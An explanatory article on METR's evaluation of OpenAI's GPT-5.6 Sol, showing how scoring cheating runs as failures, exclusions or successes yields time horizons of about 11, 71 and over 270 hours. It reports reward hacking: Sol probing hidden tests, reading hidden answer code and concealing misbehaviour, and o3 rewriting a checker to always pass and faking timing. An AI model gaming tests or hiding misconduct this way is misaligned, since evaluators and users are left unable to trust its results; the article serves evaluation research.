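# METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

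## What METR tested and the three numbers it reported

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, mainly to judge how dangerous they might become. On 26 June 2026 it published a short report on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest and strongest model. METR tested Sol on a set of software tasks. It normally sums up the results in a single figure, the 50% time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. This time it published three: about 11 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

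METR calculated all three time horizons from the same data but treated the attempts in which Sol cheated differently. It counted them as failures in one estimate, excluded them from another, and counted them as successes in the third. Choosing between the estimates would require knowing how often Sol would have solved the same tasks without cheating, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

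### The organisation and the model

METR's main worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) divides the organisation's work into assessing that risk, measuring the capabilities that could lead to it, and finding out how well automated monitoring of AI systems works. The time horizon is part of the work on capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because AI benchmark scores are hard to relate to the real world. Nobody can tell from a score of 60% what work a model could take over, but the length of a task in human hours is at least easy to picture. METR's plot of time horizons by model became famous. Transformer's news article about the Sol test, *GPT-5.6 cheats so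 much its testers couldn’t measure it*, calls the plot "Exhibit A for the exponential increase in AI capabilities".

OpenAI announced Sol on the day METR published its report. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents it as the flagship of a family of three models, above the cheaper Terra and Luna, and reports a record score for it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the computer's command line. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released Sol only to a small group of trusted partners. The safety document for the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), reports a finding consistent with METR's. In coding work, GPT-5.6 was more inclined than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended, though it still did so rarely.

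METR's three estimates do not apply directly to later versions of Sol or to the models that replaced it. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the general release on 9 July. On 6 August it gave paying ChatGPT users an updated Sol but kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Newer OpenAI models have since replaced Sol as the flagship, and by September researchers were testing one of them, GPT-6 Astra, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

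OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a variant that METR calls "railfree", and Sol's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR informally understood this review as a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions because of it. But it also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the report as formal oversight. OpenAI's review probably matters less for the time horizons than for METR's views on risk, since METR supplied the tasks and did the scoring.

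### What a 50% time horizon measures

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's results, describes it similarly, as the time people need for software tasks that an AI has an even chance of solving.

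A child doing jigsaw puzzles also has a time horizon, based on how long an adult needs for each puzzle. If the child finishes nearly all of the five-minute puzzles, about half of the forty-minute ones, and hardly any of the three-hour ones, the child's 50% time horizon is forty minutes. This doesn't measure how long the child worked, which might have been twenty minutes or a whole afternoon.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, explains that a time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. A time horizon of 11 hours therefore does not mean, as people often assume, that Sol worked unattended for 11 hours, or that it could. On tasks that they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer builds up in steps. METR does not publish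 exact running times because they vary with the company that hosts the model and with the set-up. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also warns against reading Sol's time horizon as the time it can work unattended.

The human times come mostly from people METR pays to do the tasks while timed. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For some tasks METR has no reliable timing, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The people it times start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or freelancer would, and someone who already knew it would often be faster. METR therefore thinks its times are more likely to overestimate than underestimate how long an expert would need in ordinary work.

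A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks may not have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR reads the horizon off a curve that it fits to the model's results on all the tasks together, so the horizon can come out at a length for which METR has no task.

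### The tasks, the runs and the cheating

METR tested Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that it has used since January 2026. The suite is an enlarged version of an earlier one. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less and that models were catching up with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives two examples of the tasks: training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model, which takes about four hours. Sol's three figures predate METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). For that update, METR added tasks that would take people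 far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A run is one attempt by the model at one task, and METR aims for six independent runs per task. In each run, the model works until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. Because a model produces only text, it needs a harness (METR also says "scaffold"), the software that gives the model its tools and prompts and runs it step by step. METR has several harnesses. The relevant one for Sol is a simple one called ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do, takes an action, sees the result and repeats the process.

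A program, rather than a person, usually decides whether a run has succeeded. This makes it practical to score a thousand or more runs, but it also means that a model can pass the check without doing the task. METR defines cheating as behaviour by which a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. Many researchers call this "reward hacking". A cheating run is one in which it happens. METR published two examples from Sol. In one task, Sol used its interim submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it accessed hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

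METR also reported that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness. METR can count only the cheating that its automatic searches and human reviewers catch, and the comparison covers only public models on that one harness. The harness matters because METR believes that the prompts in a harness, like the exact wording of a task, can change how often a model cheats. Press accounts tended to leave out the harness. Transformer quoted METR's sentence but stopped just before the words about it, and The Decoder wrote of the highest rate ever recorded among publicly tested models.

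METR did not say how high the cheating rate was, and its summary gives no count of cheating runs, so readers cannot check how many runs account for the differences between the three estimates. The one hint is that several of the longer tasks had no data left after METR discarded the cheating runs, so every run it could have used on those tasks was a cheating run.

### The three estimates

METR's standard method is to count cheating runs as failures. For Sol, it also reported estimates under two other rules for scoring those runs.

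| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | beyond 270 hours | none given |

METR's 95% confidence interval around an estimate shows its statistical uncertainty, or roughly how much the figure might change because METR used a limited number of tasks and runs. When counting cheating runs as successes, METR gave only a lower bound, without an exact estimate or an interval.

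At forty hours a week, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of work, 71 hours is just under two weeks, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the interval for discarding, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Other evidence suggested that no model in mid-2026 was close to that level, so the figure is better read as a sign that the remaining data barely limit how high the estimate could go.

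METR gave one headline figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is a little under five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is 8 times the bottom if the cheating runs count as failures and nearly 900 times if METR discards them.

These wide intervals don't include the uncertainty about which way of treating cheating is right. The 71-hour estimate is above the whole interval for counting cheating as failure, which ends at 40 hours, and the 11.3-hour estimate is just below the interval for discarding cheating runs, which begins at 13 hours. A reader who saw only METR's standard result and its interval could not tell that another defensible way of handling the same runs gives an estimate six times as high.

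Press accounts differ in which figures they print. eWeek gives all three. The Decoder gives the range as 11.3 to over 270 hours and omits the 71. Transformer prints the same two ends and says only that the discard result was too uncertain to use. Transformer compares the situation to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. Giving the range as "from 11 to 71 hours" is worse than omitting the 71, because it leaves out the highest estimate and most of the spread. 71 hours is about six times the standard figure, and 270 hours is about 24 times.

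The 270-hour figure lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its own tasks, so it would be just as wrong to treat it as Sol's true ability and the other two as artefacts of strict marking. eWeek rightly notes that the test does not establish that Sol can reliably do 270 hours' worth of human work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers, including the one from its standard method, to be "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol’s capabilities".

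## How scored runs become a time horizon

METR applies the rule for cheating runs at only one step, when it scores each run as a pass or a fail. The later steps are the same for all three estimates. The results still range from about 11 hours to about 71 and more than 270, because a modest change in the success rate on long tasks can change the horizon greatly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes the steps METR still follows.

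### How long a task takes people

METR gives every task a single human time. When several people have completed a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, multiplying them together and taking the square root for two people, the cube root for three, and so on. Times of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better. In a January note on the limits of the metric, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

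Failed human attempts don't count toward the estimate of a task's length. Many of METR's contractors failed for reasons that have little relevance to an AI, such as boredom, an interruption, or a pay scheme that made it worth giving up early on a hard task. But leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

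The experts' estimates, which METR uses for 29% of the tasks, are rough. In a March research note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. These errors probably inflate the strongest models' horizons, because the longest recorded task times are more likely to be overestimates. A rough correction cut the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that then had the longest horizon, by roughly 25 to 40%.

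The known faults in the human times bias the time-horizon estimates in opposite directions. Correcting any one of them would change an estimate by much less than the gap between 11 and 270 hours.

### Passes, failures and weights

METR aims for six runs per task (the original paper had about eight) and records each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a graded score, and for most of these the pass mark is the target score METR gave the human testers. For five open-ended machine-learning tasks, METR instead fixes the human time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about that long.

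Reviewers then check the runs flagged for cheating, and METR scores those that cheated under one of its three rules.

The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of various sizes. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR reduces the weight of tasks from large families. Each task in a family of *n* tasks has weight 1/√*n*. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has weight 1/4, and the whole family has weight 4, compared with 1 for a family with a single task. This weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. METR found that removing it changes horizons by less than 10%.

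In the formula in METR's March note, a task's weight doesn't depend on how many runs it has, so a task with one run left after the others are discarded counts as much as a task with all six.

### Fitting the curve

METR next fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success *p* on a task from its human time *t*:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a - b\,\log_2(t)$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, which are nine to one for a 90% chance and even for a 50% chance. The full left side is the natural logarithm of those odds, called the log odds, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The log₂(*t*) on the right counts doublings, so going from one hour to 16 hours is four doublings. With *t* in hours, *a* is the log odds on a one-hour task, and the slope *b* is how much the log odds fall each time the human time doubles.

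The 50% time horizon is the point where the log odds reach zero. There *a* equals *b* log₂(*t*), and therefore

$$t = 2^{a/b}$$

METR picks the *a* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable, taking the weights into account. It fits each model separately, so other models' results don't affect Sol's curve.

Because *a*/*b* is an exponent, a small change in the slope can have a large effect on the horizon. In March 2026, METR found that its software had been applying a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% on the same runs.

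### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A model attempts only one-hour and 16-hour tasks. It solves the one-hour tasks 90% of the time and never cheats on them. Of its 20 runs on the 16-hour tasks, 7 are honest successes, 7 are honest failures, and 6 are cheating runs that the scoring program passed.

With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates, so we can calculate the horizon by hand. The odds on a one-hour task are nine to one, so *a* is the logarithm of 9, or 2.20. If the cheating runs count as failures, the model passes 7 of 20 runs on the long tasks, which is 35%, or log odds of −0.62. The log odds fall by 2.82 over four doublings of task length, so *b* is about 0.70. Dividing *a* by *b* puts the horizon about 3.12 doublings above one hour, which is 2 to the power of 3.12, or about 8.7 hours.

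| Treatment of cheating runs | Passes on 16-hour tasks | Log odds at 16 hours | Slope *b* | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 7 of 20 (35%) | −0.62 | 0.70 | about 8.7 hours |
| Discard | 7 of 14 (50%) | 0 | 0.55 | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 13 of 20 (65%) | +0.62 | 0.39 | about 47 hours |

Re-scoring six runs nearly doubles the success rate on the long tasks but makes the time horizon more than five times as long. In every case, the curve starts at 90% at one hour. A higher success rate at 16 hours makes the curve slope down more gently, so task length must double more times before the success rate falls to 50%.

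The effect also grows as the rate rises. Moving from 35% to 50% nearly doubles the horizon, while moving from 50% to 65% nearly triples it. At 80%, the horizon would be about 1,800 hours. At 90%, the same rate as on the one-hour tasks, the curve would be flat, so there would be no horizon.

The 47-hour figure also differs from the other two because it is nearly three times as long as the longest task in the example. The model has not attempted a 47-hour task, so the figure depends entirely on the assumption that the log odds of success keep falling at the same rate per doubling of task length beyond 16 hours.

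The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success four times in five, is much steadier here because it lies between the two lengths of task that the model attempted. It is about 2.2 hours when cheating counts as failure and about 4.2 hours when cheating counts as success.

### When more successes shorten the horizon

Suppose the invented model passes 60% of its runs on 16-hour tasks. If it solves 90% of the one-hour tasks, its horizon is about 30 hours. If it solves 99% of them, its horizon drops to about 21 hours, even though it is better at short tasks and no worse at long ones. The curve must fall from 99% to 60% over the same four doublings of task length, so it is steeper and reaches 50% sooner.

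In this two-length example, the reversal happens only when the horizon is longer than the longest tasks. If the success rate on 16-hour tasks is 35%, the same improvement on one-hour tasks lengthens the horizon from 8.7 to about 11.5 hours.

The same oddity appears in METR's real data. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening, which lengthens the horizon. Of the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had a much shorter horizon after the change, probably because its original horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

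Ignoring chance and undetected cheating, Sol's honest success rate on any one task must lie between the rate with cheating runs counted as failures and the rate with them counted as successes. The first assumes that none of those runs would have succeeded honestly, and the second assumes that all of them would have.

Counting cheating runs as failures can, however, lengthen the horizon. If the rise from 90% to 99% on the invented one-hour tasks came from cheating runs, the horizon would be 30 hours with those runs counted as failures and 21 hours with them counted as successes. Sol's estimates are in the expected order, and METR's loss of all data on several long tasks suggests that much of the cheating was on long tasks, where counting it as failure shortens the horizon. But Sol's horizon without cheating is not mathematically guaranteed to be at least 11.3 hours.

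### Where the interval comes from

METR gets its 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new data sets at random from the original. For each new data set, it draws task families with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and runs within each task, in the same way. It then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

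The invented model shows why these intervals can extend so much further above the estimate than below it. With cheating runs discarded, the model has 7 passes in 14 runs and a horizon of 16 hours. If only those 14 runs are redrawn, just under 3% of draws have 3 or fewer passes, and just under 3% have 11 or more. Three passes would cut the horizon to about 5.7 hours, roughly a third of the original, while 11 would raise it to nearly 900 hours, about 55 times the original.

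With cheating runs discarded, Sol's interval is lopsided in the same way. Its upper end is about 160 times the estimate of 71 hours, while the estimate is less than six times the lower end.

The interval mostly reflects which tasks are in the suite. METR noted when it released Time Horizon 1.1 that the bootstrap overstates how much a result would vary if the same tasks were run again. The interval leaves out errors in the human times, though adding them made intervals only 14% wider in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. It also leaves out the choice of how to treat cheating, which more draws can't capture because METR makes that choice before the first bootstrap draw.

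### Other curves for the same results

Statisticians have tried alternatives to the logistic curve. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian published a reanalysis in October 2026 that covers the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Its data end with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it does not include Sol.

Nguyen and Fithian start from a version that METR tried in March, in which all models share one slope *b* and only *a* differs. METR compared versions by fitting each curve without one task family and testing how well it predicted the results on that family. The shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar test, and the shared slope beat METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

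A shared slope shortens long horizons and makes them less sensitive to re-scoring, which can then shift the curve but not flatten it. METR's March results imply a horizon of a little over eight hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with a shared slope, compared with 12 hours with its own slope. In the invented example, fixing the slope at 0.70 and weighting both task lengths equally changes the horizons from 8.7, 16 and 47 hours to about 8.7, 14 and 23. A shared slope would probably also narrow the spread between Sol's three estimates, though it could not eliminate it.

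Nguyen and Fithian then relaxed the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced log₂(*t*) with a spline, a flexible curve built from smoothly joined pieces, and required only that longer tasks never be easier than shorter ones. All the models share this spline, which converts human time to difficulty for AI.

The curve relating how long a task takes people to how hard it is for AI turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 3 minutes are therefore about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so a model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

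A more elaborate version gives every task its own difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes humans, its task family and the task itself. It also accounts for the tendency of runs on the same task to have the same outcome. If runs were independent, the shared-slope curve would predict that all of a model's runs on a task agree in about 60% of cases, but they agree in 83%. Six runs on one long task therefore give far less information than six runs on six different tasks, and a few tasks with heavy cheating could account for much of the difference between Sol's estimates.

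Both new versions predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the three shared-slope fits are nearly identical.

The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes is therefore no reason to raise or lower an estimate of 11 hours, because the straight line describes the data fairly well from 30 minutes to about a day. That fit doesn't support estimates of 71 or 270 hours. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the line should continue beyond them. Difficulty might level off again, or it might rise more steeply.

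If difficulty levelled off as tasks got longer, a model could go from a 71-hour to a 270-hour horizon with little real improvement. If difficulty rose steeply, a straight line drawn from shorter tasks would put the horizon too high. A better curve can't settle how to score the cheating, since all these statistical models take each run's pass or fail as given.

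## Counting cheating runs as failures: about 11 hours

METR's standard method counts cheating runs as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Of the three treatments, this one has the strongest case for being the default, because it fits the purpose of the tasks and lets readers compare Sol with earlier models. It is much weaker as an estimate of what Sol could do within the rules, because it assumes that Sol would have failed every run in which it cheated if it had not cheated.

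### Why METR fails a cheating run

A time horizon compares a model with people doing the same task. METR generally gives those people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, so a human time of ten hours means a skilled person needs roughly that long to solve the task as set. A person who extracted the answer from hidden source code, as METR (2026) caught Sol doing on one task, might finish in minutes. Crediting Sol with the full human time for such a run would compare its shortcut with a person's full solution.

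An older OpenAI model, o3, is a more extreme example. One of METR's tasks asks for a program to solve competition problems in the programming language Rust. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3 replaced the function that checks the solutions with one that always reports a pass. It then returned the same trivial program for every problem and got a perfect score. The score was evidence of some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure.

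### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6

Another reason for the standard rule is that METR applied it to earlier models, so Sol's 11.3 hours, unlike the other two estimates, can be compared with their horizons. The most useful comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its measurements on 20 February 2026. METR had released the Time Horizon 1.1 suite three weeks earlier, so it tested both models on the same tasks.

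METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. That figure is out of date because on 3 March METR corrected the mistake that had made its curves too flat. The software had been subtracting a penalty, the square of the slope, from the quantity it maximised, a technique called regularization. The flatter curves made strong models' horizons too long but tended to make weak models' too short, because most of the tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon. METR made the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, so it now has no practical effect.

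METR's March note gives a corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the new interval as 5 to 66 hours.

| Model and estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | about 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
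| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

METR tested Sol after the correction, so Sol's 11.3 hours should be compared with Opus 4.6's corrected figure of 12 hours. Sol's figure is about 6% lower. It would have been 22% below the old figure, but most of that gap would have been an artefact of the software. Transformer described the two models as roughly on par. Both are below the 16 hours or more that The Decoder cites for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model.

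A 6% difference means very little here. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the original 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. In an example from METR's March note, leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts the corrected horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few open-ended machine-learning tasks, including the Rust one on which o3 had cheated. Opus 4.6 passed every run of that task, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed a quarter. METR thought the high scores looked legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

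Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, which is a reason to trust the comparison more than the wide intervals suggest. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so if the suite happens to contain unusually easy ones, every model's horizon is too long. Part of this error cancels when two models take the same tasks. Less of it probably cancels for Sol, because cheating changed Sol's results on particular tasks in ways unrelated to their difficulty.

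The bigger problem is that the same rule can affect two models very differently. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, the collection that supplies 157 of the 228 tasks in the current suite, though o3 cheated heavily on the much smaller set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. If a model rarely cheats, the way METR scores cheating has little effect on its time horizon. In the invented example from the previous section, changing one run in a hundred on the 16-hour tasks from a fail to a pass would lengthen the horizon only from 8.7 to 9.0 hours.

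The choice of rule for counting cheating runs changes Sol's horizon more than twentyfold. METR had a milder version of this problem with GPT-5.4, for which it also published two scores. Because METR caught Sol cheating unusually often, the standard rule probably lowers Sol's horizon more than those of the models it is compared with. It is unclear how much the rule lowered Opus 4.6's horizon. METR also chooses a harness for each model after trials on a small set of development tasks, so some of the difference between two models may come from their harnesses.

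The comparison therefore suggests only that, on these tasks, Sol's legitimate successes gave it about the same time horizon as Opus 4.6. It doesn't establish whether Sol was as capable as Opus 4.6, or much more capable but more inclined to cheat.

### Setting the honest chance to zero

Suppose that on some task Sol succeeds honestly in a share *s* of its runs and cheats in a share *c*. Let *q* be the chance that a run in which it cheated would have succeeded if Sol had kept to the rules. Its honest success rate on the task is then

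$$p = s + cq$$

METR can count *s* and *c* if it catches all the cheating, but it can't observe *q*. When METR counts cheating runs as failures and reads the result as honest ability, it assumes *q* is zero for every task on which Sol cheated.

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because cheating on a task doesn't show that the model couldn't have done it properly. NIST, the US government's standards institute, explains that a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good results, can settle on unintended solutions if these earn a high reward. Nothing in that process limits the shortcuts to tasks that are too hard for the model. A model could also probe a task's hidden tests, as Sol did, while writing a good solution, and METR would still count the whole run as a failure.

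In the invented example, the model passed 7 of 20 long runs and had a horizon of 8.7 hours when all six cheating runs counted as failures. If the model could have solved the task honestly in two of those six, its true success rate would be 9 in 20 and its horizon about 12.7 hours, so the standard rule would have made the horizon roughly a third too short.

Undetected cheating has the opposite effect, because a cheating run that nobody flags still counts as a success. If two of the seven apparently honest successes were runs that the model would have failed without cheating, the true success rate would be 5 in 20, and the horizon would be about 6.3 hours rather than 8.7. If both errors occurred together, they would cancel exactly, and the standard rule would happen to give the right answer.

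The 11.3-hour estimate is a lower bound on Sol's honest ability only if METR caught all the cheating and counting those runs as failures didn't raise the estimate. A few extra failures on short tasks can lengthen a strong model's estimated horizon by flattening the fitted curve. METR notes that a success rate of 90% on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% can be enough to flatten it substantially.

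METR also found that reasonable alternatives to its standard curve reduce the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% cut would lower Sol's horizon from 11.3 hours to a little over 7. Even with the standard curve, the confidence interval extends down to 5 hours. That lower bound is the better figure for anyone who needs a cautious minimum, but it still depends on METR having caught nearly all the cheating that mattered.

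### Usable performance and underlying capability

A defender of the standard rule can reply that whether Sol could have solved a task honestly doesn't matter to someone who wants the job done. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while preserving everything it does. A version that reached the target by returning stored answers would be useless to a trader, even if Sol could have written a real one. If 11.3 hours is a measure of usable performance, meaning how often Sol delivers a legitimate solution when set a task, then METR doesn't need to know *q*, because a run in which Sol cheated on a task it could have solved is still a failure. The only remaining error is undetected cheating, which usually makes the figure too high.

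I find no flaw in that as a reply about this test.

This estimate is hard to apply to other work because METR has several reviewers looking for cheating and most users have none. METR reports that it or OpenAI observed a tendency in Sol to conceal misbehaviour, and a user who accepts a fake solution may be worse off than one who knows the model failed.

However, Sol may cheat less on many ordinary jobs, because they have no hidden tests or answer files to find. Transformer reported that when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own employees, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. That count covers behaviour such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so it isn't a cheating rate in METR's sense, but it suggests that serious misbehaviour was rare in everyday use.

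What the estimate means for a user also depends on how well they know the code. In a small test on METR's internal code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 11.3 hours would take a maintainer between about 40 minutes and two and a quarter hours. For a maintainer deciding what to hand over to Sol, the estimate therefore suggests tasks of that size, rather than tasks that would take them a day and a half.

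Risk assessors use "capability" to mean what a model could do if it tried, including with a better prompt or after further training. If the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats, as METR believes, new instructions could move Sol's standard horizon well away from 11.3 hours without any change to the model. This sensitivity to wording is acceptable in a measure of usable performance, which depends on the conditions of use, but it is a serious defect in a measure of capability.

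A model might fail tasks on purpose to seem less able than it is, and its failures would then be poor evidence of its capability. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped to establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also found many cases of cheating. A cheating run that METR marks as a failure can also be poor evidence of capability, since the model may have been able to do the task without cheating.

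Whether the estimate is too high or too low matters more to a risk assessor than to a user. Many AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities, so an estimate that is too low could leave a model with too few safeguards. METR focused on capability when it tested Sol because it thinks limited capability, more than good behaviour, keeps down the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models. For assessing that risk, a failure is reassuring only if Sol couldn't have done the task, but the standard rule also counts runs as failures when Sol chose to cheat.

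## Counting cheating runs as successes: beyond 270 hours

If METR had accepted every pass its scoring programs recorded, Sol's time horizon would have exceeded 270 hours. This is the weakest of the three figures as an estimate of how much skilled work Sol can do. It is still useful in other ways, and METR had already found a use for a similar figure on an earlier model.

### The case for taking the scorer at its word

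Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test takes skill. One of METR's tasks asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the test compared the program's output with a known correct answer. METR reported in 2025 that o3 wrote code that searched the running test for the answer the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so its program seemed almost infinitely fast. Doing this required a good understanding of the scoring code, the programming language and the chip.

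The argument is stronger still for cybersecurity tasks, which make up part of the suite. METR noted that because these tasks already expect a model to hack, it might treat them as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. A model that breaks into the scoring program instead of the server it was assigned has arguably still shown the ability the task was meant to test.

A risk assessor may also want to know what a model can achieve by any means, because a model that escapes human control won't keep to the rules of a task. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it also calculated the horizon with successful cheating runs counted as successes, to check whether its standard rule had led it to miss a dangerous level of ability. This raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to about 3 hours 48 minutes. When METR also removed seven faulty tasks, the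 estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours.

METR judged at the time that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. Since even the most generous scoring gave a reassuring result, METR didn't have to decide how much real ability the cheating runs reflected. This reasoning fails for Sol because 270 hours is far above 20.

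The success treatment also spares reviewers from deciding what counts as cheating, because every recorded pass counts as a success. One METR task allows only a small set of operations, but models often use forbidden ones and score very well because the scoring program doesn't catch them all. METR could not tell whether the models were exploiting the weak check or had forgotten the instruction. Under either of the other treatments, a reviewer has to classify such a run, and any cheating run the reviewers miss distorts the estimate.

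An evaluator who never looked for cheating would have published roughly this figure, giving Sol more than 20 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's standard method puts the two models about level. In *Sol loves to cheat*, the software developer jumploops (2026) describes a similar but smaller surprise, discovering that Sol had started to cheat only after building an automated set-up that reached 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

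### Setting the honest chance to one

In the previous section's formula, *p* = *s* + *cq*, counting cheating runs as failures sets *q*, the chance that a cheating run would have succeeded honestly, to zero. Counting them as successes sets it to one, so the success rate becomes the share of honest successes plus the share of cheating runs:

$$p = s + c$$

Using the 270-hour figure as a measure of what Sol can do without cheating means assuming that Sol could have solved the task properly in every run where it cheated.

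This is a strong assumption. The invented model in the worked example succeeded in half (7 of 14) of the long runs in which it followed the rules. Counting its six cheating runs as successes means assuming that it would have succeeded in all six without cheating. That could be true if the model cheated only on tasks it found easy, perhaps to save effort. But if it tends to cheat when it gets stuck, *q* is more likely to be below one half than close to one.

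A smaller uncertainty is whether this estimate counts failed cheating attempts as successes. Many of o3's attempts to cheat failed, and a scoring program would mark those runs as failures if no one changed its results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR counted only successful cheating attempts as successes. In its summary of the Sol test, METR describes counting "the cheating attempts as legitimate successes", but it is not clear whether that includes failed attempts. If it does, the estimate is higher than the unchecked scores would have produced.

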